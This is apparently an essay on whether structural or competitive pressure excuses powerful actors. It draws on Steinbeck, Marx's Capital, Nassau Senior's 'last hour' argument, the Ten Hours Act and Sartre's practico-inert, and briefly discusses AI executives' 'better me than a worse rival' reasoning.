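# Structural Compulsion as an Excuse for Powerful Actors

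## What does it mean to say that a structure forced someone's hand?

Structural compulsion is pressure to act that comes from a social arrangement, such as market competition, rather than from any one person's command. Factory owners, government officials and the heads of AI companies all cite it when critics blame them for some harm, saying that competition left them no choice. Philosophers and social theorists disagree about how much this excuses them.

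Chapter 5 of John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a novel about farming families who lose their land during the Great Depression, contains a well-known fictional case. The landowners' representatives drive out to the tenant farms and tell the families to leave. They explain that one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families and that the bank must have its profits. They insist that the bank, not any person, is evicting the tenants, and that every man in the bank hates what it does. Later, a tenant threatens to shoot a tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver, a neighbour's son earning three dollars a day, answers that he would lose his job if he refused and that another driver would soon replace him. The tenant then proposes to go after the bank's president and directors. The driver says that maybe "there's nobody to shoot," since he has heard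 that the bank takes its own orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close.

*Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a dialogue between two political theorists about power, ends on that line. In Steinbeck's chapter, the tenant then replies that the eviction is not like lightning or an earthquake, because people made it and people can change it. The driver also expects a couple of extra dollars if he has an "accident" and caves in the house of a family that has not moved out, which complicates his defence. The threat of losing his job excuses the ploughing but not the bonus, though he is poor enough that his youngest child has never had shoes.

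### How a structure puts pressure on people

A structure consists of the rules, positions and accumulated results of past action that determine which options people have and what they give up by choosing each one. Zoning laws are rules, and "landlord" and "chief executive" are positions. Hayward gives an example of accumulated results, which are easier to overlook. From the New Deal to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration, a US agency that guaranteed home loans, insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American housing. Less than two percent of those mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency guaranteed white buyers' loans only if they bought in racially exclusive areas. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, but white families owned the houses and had an interest in protecting their value, and local governments had the power to spend taxes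 on their own residents only. A family that moves to a suburb for lower taxes and better services is pursuing an ordinary interest, but many such moves together help keep poorer and Black families out of decent housing.

Structures seldom remove an option altogether. Hayward argues that they penalize some acts and reward others, which produces predictable patterns without fixing what any individual does. Lukes, who disagrees with her about much else, also holds that such constraints never leave only one possible action. A student can be idle and insolent, for example, but will get lower grades. When people say that a structure "forced" them, they usually mean that refusing would have had severe consequences, and it is then fair to ask how severe.

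A small example shows how competition can penalize an owner for protecting workers. Suppose ten workshops make identical shirts. Each shirt costs $9 to make, including $2 for ventilation that keeps cotton dust out of the workers' lungs, and sells for $10. One owner switches off the ventilation, which lowers his cost to $7, and cuts his price to $8.50. Buyers move to the cheaper shirt. An owner who keeps her ventilation on can hold her price at $10 and lose her customers, or match $8.50 and lose 50 cents on every shirt. Either way, she eventually closes. If she and the others switch off their ventilation too, competition may push the price down to $8. Every workshop then earns $1 a shirt, as it did at the start, but all the workers breathe dust. Nobody ordered this outcome, and all ten owners might have preferred to keep the ventilation on, but any owner who did so alone would have lost customers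 or money.

But if the ventilation had cost 50 cents a shirt and the rival had cut his price to $9.50, the careful owner could have matched him and still earned 50 cents a shirt, leaving her poorer but still in business. Slack is this room to act differently without losing the business or, for a politician, the office. Two owners in the same market can have very different amounts of it.

Some theorists say that a market not only puts pressure on owners but dominates them. Impersonal domination is subjection to a structure that no one directs, and it may bind the powerful as well as the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces one version to William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, in which producers must make whatever is most profitable or lose the market to those who do. They can contest this only by selling something better or cheaper, which keeps the market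 going as before. In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis finds a similar idea in *The Grand Illusion*, Jean Renoir's film about French prisoners and their German captors in the First World War: the machinery of war traps everyone who takes part, including the ruling classes.

Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett reject this use of "domination". As neorepublicans, they hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the discretionary power to interfere with her choices. To be dominated, for them, is to have a master, and a market can't be one, though at most it can give some people power over others. On their view, the market puts pressure on the shirt owner without dominating her, but she does dominate her workers. The dispute matters for theories of freedom, but it settles less about blame than one might expect. An owner whom the market dominates may still have slack, and an owner with no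 slack may have an excuse whether or not we call her dominated.

### Explaining an act and excusing it

The story of the ten workshops explains why the fans went off, and might even have allowed an observer to predict it. That does not yet show that the owners were blameless, because we often rightly blame people for doing predictable things. Hayward discusses a local official who passes zoning rules that keep apartment buildings out of a wealthy suburb. The people who would need to rent those apartments live elsewhere, so they cannot vote in the suburb, and neighbouring towns compete for the same investment and affluent residents. Anyone who hopes to change zoning needs to understand these pressures, but Hayward still allows that one may hold the official morally responsible.

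She also warns that an arrangement can be unjust, and open to change, even where nobody deserves blame for it. A defender of the suburbs would make the reverse mistake by arguing that there is nothing wrong with the resulting inequality because no "bad men" planned it.

A plea of compulsion is a claim that structural compulsion removes or reduces the speaker's responsibility for their actions. Judging such a plea requires distinguishing a justification, which is a reason to think the act was not wrong, from an excuse, which admits the act was bad but asks for less blame or none. The philosopher J. L. Austin illustrated the difference in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) with a dropped tea-tray. If I say I dropped it because an emotional storm was about to break out and a crash would head it off, I am offering a justification. If I say I dropped it because there was a wasp, I am offering an excuse.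 In the shirt trade, an owner who switches off her fans and argues that closure would have hurt her workers more than the dust is justifying her decision. If she concedes that she wronged them but asks who else would have accepted ruin, she is offering an excuse.

Austin thought that "I had no choice" fitted these categories awkwardly. A person who says it may have an excuse or a justification and still accept responsibility for the act. The defence of duress in criminal law is a clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of an intruder who threatens to shoot a woman unless she shoots someone else. If she gives in, she has still weighed her reasons, and her defence is that we cannot reasonably expect more of a person in that position. The entry therefore rejects the older view that every excuse is a denial of responsibility, and separates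 duress from insanity, where the accused claims to have been unable to respond to reasons.

Executives who cite competition are making a plea much closer to duress than to insanity. Like people who plead duress, they say that they understood the situation and weighed the consequences. Their plea therefore depends on what we can reasonably expect of someone in their position, and a threat to market share is much easier to withstand than a threat to one's life. Even a sound plea may help them only a little. Austin observed that most excuses improve the speaker's position without clearing them completely.

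When applied to pleas of compulsion, an alibi is a plea that deflects responsibility even though it is false or insufficient. This is looser than the courtroom sense, which is evidence that the accused was somewhere else. The owner who could have earned 50 cents a shirt with her fans on offers a false alibi if she tells an inspector that ventilation would have bankrupted her. If another owner truly faced bankruptcy but knew that the dust would kill several of her workers, the same plea would be true but insufficient.

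### Three forms of the plea

Someone who says "I had no choice" is claiming that every alternative would have meant losing the firm, the job or the office. Charles Prince, then chief executive of the bank Citigroup, came close to saying this in 2007 when he remarked that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. One can test such a claim by checking whether the speaker had enough profits or reserves to act differently, and what happened to rivals who held back. Even a true claim can be a weak excuse if the speaker knowingly created the constraint, for instance by borrowing so much that the firm could not survive a pause.

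"It would have happened anyway" is a claim about what other people would have done. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, made it about arms exports in July 2002. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, on the website Butterflies and Wheels, quotes his remark from *The Mirror* that Britain could stop its defence industry if it wanted to, but someone else would then supply the arms. Because Blair grants that Britain has a choice, evidence that it has one does not rebut him. A critic would have to show that no other supplier was ready, or that the replacement would have come later or on a smaller scale.

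Butterflies and Wheels replies that the argument, known as the replacement argument, fails even when its facts are right. Suppose that one of a group of young men is determined that they will rob an old person, and nobody can talk him out of it. If one of his companions carries out the robbery instead, that companion is plainly not blameless. The example is good, but the article is less convincing when it adds that theories which judge acts by their consequences cannot support the argument at all. Such theories usually compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, which is the comparison Blair invited. Ordinary judgments of responsibility seem to involve this comparison too. In *If not me, then who?*, the psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg based their model of those judgments on the probability that the outcome would have been different with someone else in the person's place.

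The argument "better me than a worse rival" adds a ranking of the competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that if AI companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. People who reason this way are offering a justification, because they claim that taking part is right. Their argument also depends on more facts than Blair's did. The rival must be ready to step in and likely to do more harm, and the speaker's participation must hold the rival back. The last condition fails if an eleventh shirtmaker enters the trade because she is kinder than the other ten, then finds that she too must switch off her fans. She has displaced nobody and has probably pushed the price down further.

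Speakers often combine the three claims, though they are hard to reconcile. Someone who had no choice about taking part can hardly also claim credit for deciding to take part for the good of the world. And if exactly the same thing would have happened anyway, the speaker's presence has not made it any better. Steinbeck's driver combines two of the claims without contradiction, since if he refused, he would lose his job and another man would drive the tractor. Both claims are probably true of him.

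### Why power makes the question harder

The driver has almost no say over the terms on which he works. The people who run a large bank, a ministry or a leading AI company also face real competition, but they lobby legislators, set technical standards and write contracts that smaller firms have to accept. The officials who designed the federal mortgage programme worked under political constraints, and they created the constraints that American towns and homeowners acted under for decades. A powerful actor who cites structural pressure may have helped to build the structure.

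Lukes argues that because power is always a power to act or not to act, people whom a structure leaves unable to do otherwise are, to that extent, powerless. A chief executive who pleads complete compulsion is therefore denying that he has any power over the matter, and we can check that denial against what he manages to do when he wants something. Lukes wants to keep power tied to persons and organisations partly because he distrusts powerful people who escape their responsibilities by "blaming the system".

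Lukes's main example is the US government's slow response when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. Paul McHale, one of his assistant secretaries, conceded that the Pentagon could physically have moved combat troops into the city without the governor's consent, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. McHale was justifying a choice, although his remark is easily mistaken for a claim that the government had none. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his own governor's plea to wait for formal requests for help and sent food and a rescue team. Lukes infers that the officials were constrained partly by their beliefs about their limits, and that the real limits of power are a matter of contested judgment. The comparison with Evans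 is not quite fair, since he took a much smaller constitutional risk than a defence secretary would by sending soldiers. It does show that a rule one official treats as absolute may seem to another like something that can be broken for a good reason.

Hayward accepts that too much talk of structural constraint can help powerful people evade moral responsibility. She replies that looking only for culprits lets everyone else evade what the philosopher Iris Marion Young called political responsibility, a shared, forward-looking duty to change unjust structures. This duty does not depend on being to blame. Lukes agrees that it exists and adds that people can owe it because of the office they hold, even for harms they did nothing to cause.

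In the shirt trade, "I could not keep the fans on alone" is therefore an incomplete answer from the largest of the ten owners. She could have asked for a law requiring ventilation in every workshop, which would have removed the penalty for keeping the fans on. If she lobbied against such a law, she helped maintain the pressure she now uses as an excuse. The same excuse would be much more believable from an owner with two sewing machines and no access to legislators.

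## Did Marx excuse the individual capitalist?

A factory owner could quote several sentences from Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867) in self-defence. In the preface, Marx explains that individuals appear in the book only as "personifications of economic categories". The capitalist appears as someone who does what capital requires, whatever his temperament or religion. Marx adds that his approach, more than any other, rules out blaming a person for relations "whose creature he socially remains".

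In the preface, *relations* are all that Marx declines to blame the individual for. A mill owner in 1867 had not invented wage labour or the private ownership of mills, and he would have had to live with both even if he disapproved of them. Marx does not say there whether the owner is to blame for keeping an eight-year-old at work until half past eight in the evening.

Marx also borrowed a theatrical term, *Charaktermaske* or "character mask", for the economic roles in which people deal with each other. English translations often reduce it to "characters". The comparison is a poor excuse for the capitalist because, unlike an actor playing a murderer, he does real harm when he sets long hours in his mill.

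The chapter on the working day gives more support to the plea of compulsion. Marx argues there that overwork does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition confronts each of them with "external coercive laws". An imagined worker in the same chapter tells his employer that he may be a model citizen and a member of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. On Marx's argument, such an employer may still have to lengthen the day. But a few lines before the passage on coercive laws, Marx writes that capital is reckless of workers' health "unless under compulsion from society". He thought a law could counter the pressure of competition, and much of the chapter is a history of people trying to pass one.

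### The potters who asked for a law

Marx attached a footnote to the sentence about coercive laws. It concerns 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, which had petitioned for "some legislative enactment" on children's labour because no agreement among the manufacturers could prevent its evils. Marx's quotation ends before the reason, which appears in Hansard's *bill 55 second reading*, from the record of parliamentary debates. Only some of the employers would have consented to an agreement. The petitioners knew what the work did to children, since they listed stunted growth, a tendency to consumption and distortion of the spine.

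Marx dates the petition to the beginning of 1863. It may be somewhat older, because it also asked for a commission of inquiry, and Hansard records that the Home Secretary already had the first report of the Children's Employment Commission by June 1863. The government's bill to bring earthenware under the Factory Acts followed in 1864, and the London Miner and Workman Advocate described it in *Extension of the Factory acts*.

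An owner who says "I would shorten the day if my rivals did" is predicting his own behavior, and a law that binds his rivals tests that prediction. If competition is what stops him, he should welcome the law, or at least not oppose it. The 26 firms passed this test by petitioning for such a law. Their petition is weaker evidence that competition constrained the potters who refused to join an agreement. Those potters turned down a chance to shorten hours without being undercut by the petitioners, although some may have feared that others would sign and then cheat.

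That fear was reasonable. Marx reports that in 1871 the manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours while cotton was expensive. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. They had lost business under the voluntary agreement and wanted a rule that nobody could exploit.

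However, a firm that asks for a law may be acting out of self-interest. The economist Howard Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation: A Reinterpretation of Early English Experience*, argued that big textile mills had reasons of their own to favour regulating child labour. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) compares these mills to bootleggers, who profit from a ban on legal alcohol that Baptists support on principle, but expresses doubt that Marvel has quite proved his case. Wedgwood too may have expected the law to hurt smaller potteries more. This would make the firm less admirable, but it would not make its plea false, because a firm can gain from a law and still have been unable to act alone before it passed.

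The petition also leaves open what the potters owed the children in the meantime. Even if competition ruled out a much shorter day, the potters might still have been able to give the children a longer dinner break.

### Senior's last hour

A generation earlier, the cotton masters had faced the same test, and most had opposed the law. Their best-known advocate was Nassau Senior, professor of political economy at Oxford. He toured the Manchester mills in 1837 and reported to the President of the Board of Trade in the letters that make up his *Letters on the Factory Act*. He concluded that a ten-hour day would be "utterly ruinous".

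Senior's argument starts with a manufacturer who invests £100,000, of which £80,000 goes into the mill and its machines and £20,000 into raw material and wages. He spends and recovers the £20,000 about every two months, and in a year the mill produces goods worth £115,000. It runs for an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour of the working day brings in £5,000 over the year. Senior assigns the first twenty half-hours, worth £100,000, to replacing the capital. He assigns the next, worth £5,000, to wear of the building and machines, and the last two, worth £10,000, to the net profit of ten per cent. By this reckoning, cutting the day by one hour would eliminate the net profit, and cutting it by an hour and a half, as a ten-hour day required, would also leave nothing to replace worn machinery.

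Senior's mistake was to assume that income falls while costs stay the same. A mill that spins for fewer hours uses less cotton. J. Bradford DeLong, in *Senior's 'last hour'*, describes the blunder as a failure to see that less labour generally needs less working capital. Marx had made the same objection, pointing out that if the mill's day is cut to ten hours, its daily use of cotton and machinery falls in proportion.

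The table reworks Senior's mill example. Senior does not separate wages from materials, so the wage figure uses Marx's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that wages equal net profit. The last column assumes that the owner still pays a full day's wage for ten hours.

| Per year | 11½ hours | 10 hours, Senior's reasoning | 10 hours, materials and wear reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
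| Materials and wear | £95,000 | £95,000 | £82,600 |
| Wages | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | loss of £5,000 | £7,400 |

The owner loses about a quarter of his profit, which leaves him about £7,400. If the machines age just as fast when they stand idle, he is left with about £6,700. Either loss is substantial and might ruin an owner deep in debt, but most owners could bear it.

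Marx's longer refutation uses his own theory of value, on which only labour adds new value to a product. The cotton's value passes into the yarn throughout the day as the spinner works, so he does not spend most of the day "replacing" it. If wages and profit are equal, he spends half the day, 5¾ hours, earning his wage and the other half producing the owner's profit. Shortening the day by an hour and a half leaves 4¼ hours for profit, about 74 per cent of the previous amount, which agrees with the table. (The English edition has 4¾ hours and 82.6 per cent, which would be right for a cut of one hour.) One can reject the theory of value and keep the objection. In March 1844, before Marx had published anything on the subject, the Spectator was already making fun of the idea that one particular hour yields the profit.

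The table does not rebut Senior's second argument, which concerned foreign competition. Britain exported three-quarters of its cotton goods, and foreign mills, which British law could not bind, commonly ran for thirteen hours or more a day. An owner who feared foreign rivals could therefore oppose the ten-hour day without contradicting himself, as long as his fear was sincere and had some basis.

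Some of the fear was sincere. According to Senior, the factory inspector Leonard Horner, whom Marx admired for his long fight with the manufacturers, also expected "the most fatal consequences" from a ten-hour day. But Senior's figures came from manufacturers, who stood to lose, and he admitted that the figures were poor because hardly any manufacturer could say accurately what his own profits were.

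At least one manufacturer could have said more than he did. Robert Hyde Greg, who ran Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, gave evidence about his firm's costs to the Factories Inquiry Commission of 1833. Toms and Shepherd (2013), in *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution*, compared that evidence with the firm's account books and found substantial discrepancies. Greg's figures indicated low profits, high fixed costs and a serious threat from cheaper foreign producers, and they lent credibility to the argument that Senior later made. A manufacturer who misjudges his margins may plead compulsion by mistake, but Greg had books that contradicted his evidence, so his plea looks like a pretext.

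### What happened to the cotton mills

Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, and from May 1848 it limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Many owners responded with relays, which were possible because the legal factory day still ran for fifteen hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. An owner could send a woman in for half an hour, send her out, and call her back later, spreading her ten hours across the fifteen. Inspectors could not tell whether she had worked ten hours or thirteen. Marx reports that the owners defended relays as the only way to keep Britain's industrial supremacy under the Act.

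By then the law bound every British mill, so an owner could no longer say that his neighbour would undercut him if he obeyed. That pressure could return only if other owners broke the law. After the earlier Act of 1833, manufacturers who obeyed had complained to Parliament about unfair competition from those who did not.

The masters also had allies among the magistrates. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts and won the support of the magistrates in one. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge submitted a relay scheme to the inspector, who rejected it. Some months later another spinner, Robinson, was tried before the Stockport magistrates for using the identical scheme. Eskrigge presided, and two of the other three magistrates were also cotton spinners. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. An earlier Act had expressly barred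 mill owners from judging such cases.

In February 1850 a high court ruled that the law's wording did not forbid relays. Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire held angry meetings, and Parliament settled on a compromise that August. It set working hours at ten and a half on weekdays and seven and a half on Saturdays, with common starting and finishing times that made relays impossible.

The industry did not collapse. Marx cites official returns showing that the number of spindles in the United Kingdom's factories rose from 25.6 million in 1850 to 33.5 million in 1856, and the number of looms from about 301,000 to 369,000. In 1855 an inspector remarked that if Senior had been right, every cotton mill in the country would have been running at a loss since 1850. The historian Bernice Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, also concludes that the inspectors did not ruin the British economy, despite the gloomy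 predictions. Senior later changed his mind and, as Marx acknowledges, energetically supported factory legislation.

These figures refute the prediction that shorter hours would ruin the mills, whether through foreign competition or otherwise. They do not prove that shorter hours made the mills prosper, since Britain had also abolished its duties on raw cotton and steam engines were improving fast. Workers bore some of the burden. Employers cut wages in 1847 and 1848, by a quarter or more where they could, and later ran the machines so much faster that inspectors began to worry about the workers' health.

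But the survival of a whole industry under a common law is weak evidence of what one owner could have done alone. Robert Gardner's case is better evidence. In April 1844, before any law required it, he cut the day in his two large mills at Preston from twelve hours to eleven. Marx reports that over about a year Gardner got the same output at the same cost. In the weaving rooms, where the machinery had not changed, average weekly earnings rose slightly, from 10s. 1½d. to 10s. 3½d., because the weavers wasted less time. That comparison covers only a few months, and nobody knows whether cutting a second hour would have gone as smoothly. Robert Owen, however, had introduced a ten-hour day at New Lanark soon after 1810. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, relies on Owen's results when it calls the excuse of the employers who evaded the law mistaken.

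Gardner's result is hard to reconcile with Marx's footnote about the potters, which says that competition "permits them no voluntary limitation" of children's hours. Cotton masters had at least an hour of slack, but most of them did not know it because they had never tried shorter hours. They had reason not to experiment, since a mill full of expensive machines loses money whenever it stands still. Jean-Paul Sartre later traced this pressure to the owner's own earlier investments. Still, most masters had never looked for an alternative, which is different from having none.

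### Marx and Engels as accusers

Marx did not treat all of this as the blameless working of economic laws. He names Eskrigge and his firm. In 1833, silk manufacturers won an exemption by saying they would have to stop their works if they could not employ young children for ten hours a day. Marx writes that a later investigation exposed their claim as "a deliberate lie", an accusation that treats them as more than personifications. The preface sets out how he means to explain capitalism, and it leaves him free to judge individual conduct. He excuses the capitalist for being a capitalist, but not for perjury, rigging a bench of magistrates, or inventing a necessity.

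Friedrich Engels, Marx's friend and collaborator, had already gone further in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), where he accused English society of "social murder". By "society" he meant the class that held political and social power. He argued that we call it murder when one person injures another knowing that the injury will be fatal, and that society also commits murder when it puts thousands of workers in conditions it knows will kill them too early and leaves those conditions unchanged. This crime is hard to recognise, he added, because nobody sees a murderer and each death looks natural.

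The charge of murder rests on the ruling class's knowledge and its power to change things, and does not require any particular owner to be cruel. Compulsion is therefore a weak defense, because a class that writes the laws can hardly say that competition stopped it from writing different ones. It is less clear how much of the guilt falls on a single member. Engels worked for a Manchester cotton firm that his father partly owned, later became a partner, and supported Marx out of the profits, so if merely taking part in the system were murder, he would have been guilty too.

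### Does naming people mistake the system?

Some of Marx's modern readers think that blaming individuals is a step backwards from *Capital*. The German political scientist Michael Heinrich, in *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital*, points out that a capitalist who pursues ever more profit need not be greedy. Competition forces him to modernise and expand if he wants to remain a capitalist. Someone who blames greed for the results will wrongly expect better ones from more modest owners. Heinrich accepts that capitalists personify capital, but he objects to "personalisation", which explains the whole system by the wishes or malice of certain people.

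Moishe Postone, a historian who taught at the University of Chicago, thought the error could be deadly. His essay *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism* starts from the idea that capitalism appears to have two sides, one concrete (machines, goods, physical work) and the other abstract (money, finance). People are tempted to see the concrete side as natural and wholesome, and only the abstract side as capitalism. They may then look for somebody who embodies the abstract side. The Nazis cast the Jews in this role, imagining them as a rootless, invisible and enormously powerful force behind both finance and communism. On Postone's account, modern antisemitism can therefore look like a revolt against capitalism while leaving capitalism untouched.

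Postone's warning against explaining an impersonal system by a hidden will is serious, but it does not apply to the complaint against Eskrigge. The complaint is that he acquitted a man charged with using a relay scheme Eskrigge himself had devised. That was a specific decision, made in court on a particular date, and he had an obvious alternative. Critics can object to it without holding him responsible for the whole cotton trade, believing the trade would have been gentle without him, or thinking his case reveals anything about a people or a religion. The danger begins when critics move from judging what someone did to judging a kind of person, or when they excuse industrialists and direct their anger only at bankers.

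This reply does not refute Heinrich's point. Removing Eskrigge from the bench would have left every other owner with the same reason to run relays, and the Act of 1850 did more for the workers than his disgrace could have. Iris Marion Young, who also saw unjust structures as the outcome of many people's ordinary actions, drew a similar conclusion about where reformers should direct their effort. But a reformer can prefer changing a law to punishing a magistrate and still think the magistrate behaved disgracefully.

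### Can there be domination without a dominator?

William Clare Roberts gives the most political version of the impersonal reading in *Marx's Inferno* (2017). He argues that Marx modelled the first volume of *Capital* on Dante's descent through hell. Dante's damned suffer for their own incontinence, violence, fraud or treachery. On this reading, Marx attributes the same wrongs to capitalism as a system, in opposition to fellow socialists who condemned the vices of merchants and moneylenders. In Roberts's account, the market keeps everyone, including owners, dependent on the choices of countless strangers who answer to nobody. An owner who watches prices all day loses some of his ability to act on his own view of what is right.

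If Roberts is correct, the mill owner is partly right to complain that he is not free, but Gardner was in the same market and still shortened the working day.

Philip Pettit holds that only a master can dominate. If so, a price change caused by thousands of people changing their purchases is closer to bad weather, because it can reduce your options without anyone dominating you. Marxists reply that prices, unlike the weather, depend on property laws that people can repeal.

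Nicholas Vrousalis takes a position between them. He argues that structural domination involves a dominator, someone who is dominated, and "regulators", the other people and rules that hold the relation in place. A mill owner has power over a spinner partly because other owners hold the rest of the mills and the courts protect their property. The structure therefore matters a great deal, but the mill owner is still the one who dominates the spinner.

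Marx's account of the factory supports this. He describes the owner as a private legislator who drew up a code of fines for his workers and, where he could, arranged it so that he earned more when they broke the rules than when they kept them. The price of yarn may have obliged him to keep costs down, but he wrote the fines himself, and a spinner who lost part of her wages to them knew that he had.

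## How, for Sartre, do people's own acts come to compel them?

Marx described the laws of competition as constraining each capitalist from outside. In *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre tried to explain how a constraint can come from outside if only human action produces it. Sartre had become famous in the 1940s for arguing that people are always free, and he moved close to Marxism in the 1950s. He now had to show how people can make history and also be governed by the history they have made.

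### How actions turn into constraints

Sartre starts with praxis, his word for purposive action. A hungry peasant sees a wooded slope as a possible field, cuts down the trees and plants millet. His work leaves behind a field and a bare slope, and both will remain after his plans change. Sartre calls such products of past action, and the demands they place on the living, the practico-inert. It includes machines, roads, coins, debts and many institutions.

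In Sartre's best-known example, Chinese peasants cleared the hills for farmland over many generations, and each family gained a field. But tree roots had held the soil in place. Without them it washed into the rivers, raised their beds and flooded the plains. Sartre remarks that an enemy who wanted to ruin the peasants of the plain would have sent men to strip the hills, but the peasants had done it themselves. He calls a result that defeats the purposes of the people who produced it counter-finality. No single family could have caused the floods. They happened because a great many families did the same thing without deciding on it together. Iris Marion Young later borrowed the term, as McKeown notes in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, along with Sartre's idea of seriality.

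Rulers can also defeat their own purposes. In *Dialectic and History*, the historian Jairus Banaji (2021) retells Sartre's account of Spain under Philip II, whose government shipped in precious metals to make the country rich. Private individuals took gold out of the country. As the total supply of metal grew, prices rose, and wage-earners who had no means of acting together became poorer. Philip could have said that he never intended this, but that defence would rest on ignorance rather than compulsion, and it gets weaker each time the same thing happens again.

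Counter-finality explains how people can harm themselves, but not how they come to feel ordered about. Sartre explains this with exigency, the demand that manufactured things impose on the people who depend on them. A power loom runs at a certain speed and requires certain movements from whoever operates it. These demands come from people, since the loom's designers built their purposes into it, its owner will lose money if it stands idle, and a foreman keeps it running.

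Exigencies can also limit what people think of doing. Sartre argues that the nineteenth-century lathe needed one skilled operator and five to ten labourers to fetch and carry for him. French trade unions of about 1900 reproduced this hierarchy. Their skilled members took pride in their craft, and a strike succeeded only if they joined it. They therefore had little reason to build mass unions in which labourers would outvote them. Sartre thinks they could not have imagined a different arrangement until newer machines made workers interchangeable. If he is right, some people who fail to look for an alternative deserve more sympathy than the cotton masters, who did not try a shorter day even though Robert Gardner managed it in the same trade with the same looms.

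The last part of Sartre's account is seriality. A series is a collection of people united from outside by some object, in which each person adjusts to what the others do but cannot change it. Sartre's example is a bus queue on the Place Saint-Germain in Paris. The passengers do not talk to one another. They share an interest in cheap fares and a better service, but for the moment only the bus unites them, and any of them could be replaced without making a difference to it. When seats are short, each passenger is also a threat to the rest. Sartre treats a competitive market as a series too. No seller can raise his price, because the others will not raise theirs.

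### The factory owner's interest

For Sartre, a person has an interest when so much of what they are lies in some external thing that preserving and enlarging it becomes a command. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which an interest is whatever would benefit someone. His example is a French industrialist of 1830 who cautiously brings in English machinery "because it is in his interest". The man's income and his position in the town depend on his factory, so whatever threatens the factory threatens him. He sees English machines entirely in terms of how they could help or harm it.

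To illustrate the pressure with invented figures, suppose the owner sells 1,000 bolts of cloth a year at 12 francs each. Each bolt costs him 10 francs to make, so he earns 2,000 francs. A rival installs English machines, lowers his costs to 8 francs a bolt and cuts his price to 10. The owner could match that price and earn nothing. Instead he borrows money to buy machines too, which lowers his costs to 8 francs a bolt but adds 1,000 francs a year for the loan. If he still sells 1,000 bolts, now at 10 francs, he earns 1,000 francs, half of what he earned before.

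But the machines can make 3,000 bolts. He cuts his price to 9 francs to sell them all, and if he succeeds, he again makes 2,000 francs a year, the same profit as before anyone bought a machine. He can't return to his old way of working, because 1,000 bolts at 9 francs would only just pay for the loan. A third owner, who still makes cloth by hand at a cost of 10 francs a bolt, now loses a franc on every sale.

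The rival's machine put pressure on the owner to buy his own, which then put pressure on him to expand. Sartre says that the owner has installed "an irreversibility" in his own business. By expanding, he puts the third owner under the same kind of pressure that the rival put on him. Each owner experiences cost-cutting as a demand from outside, and each helps create that demand for the others. Sartre adds that one can no longer say whether profit is the owner's goal or only his means of paying for the next machine.

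The same machine also constrains the people who work at it, but Sartre thinks it does so very differently. He calls it the owner's interest and the worker's destiny. The owner gains power as the factory grows, while the worker has no stake in that growth and faces low wages, the threat of unemployment and a shorter life. The claim that competition binds owners and workers alike omits this difference.

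### Does this excuse the owner?

Part of the owner's plea is true on Sartre's account. The owner did not set the price at 10 francs, and he cannot choose to sell at 12. He may reasonably say that he had to buy machines or give up the mill. His next plea, that he had to expand, is weaker because the pressure came from a loan he took out himself. The plea still has some force, since he was also under pressure when he borrowed.

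The rival who bought the first machine is harder to excuse, because nobody had undercut him. Sartre partly excuses him on the grounds that the mere possibility of other factories importing English machines makes an owner vulnerable, so he may buy one to avoid being the last. But this excuse depends on a prediction about what his rivals will do. If two owners each buy because they expect the other to, both predictions come true, even though they might both have held off if they had talked. An owner who wants to expand also has a reason to overestimate his rivals' ambitions.

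The exigency also does not cover everything the owner does. The going price compels him to make cloth for less than 9 francs, but it does not compel him to lock the fire doors or, if he has 2,000 francs a year to spare, to make every saving he can. "The factory requires it" is short for "the factory will fail without it, and I want to keep the factory," so the claim depends partly on what the owner wants.

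Leaving it out is close to what Sartre called bad faith in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Bad faith is lying to oneself about one's freedom, often by pretending to be a thing with a fixed nature. Sartre's example is a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and too precise. He is playing at being a waiter, as if he were a waiter in the way an inkwell is an inkwell. He acts as though he had to get up at five every morning, when he could stay in bed and risk being fired. Sartre notes that customers do not want a grocer who dreams, so they encourage such performances.

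The waiter is an odd target for criticism, since dismissal might leave him without a living. The example suits the mill owner better, because he can usually sell the mill and still support himself. Hayim draws a similar connection between Sartre's two periods when she writes that a person who serves an interest is merely obeying the "inert expectation" of things. She associates this with what Sartre called seriousness, the habit of treating values as facts about the world that nobody chose.

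One can also take the charge of bad faith too far. For Sartre, people deceive themselves as much when they deny the facts of their situation as when they deny their freedom. An owner who says he will lose a franc on every bolt at the going price is reporting a fact. He falls into bad faith when he says that, as a businessman, he can't ask himself whether to go on.

### Algeria

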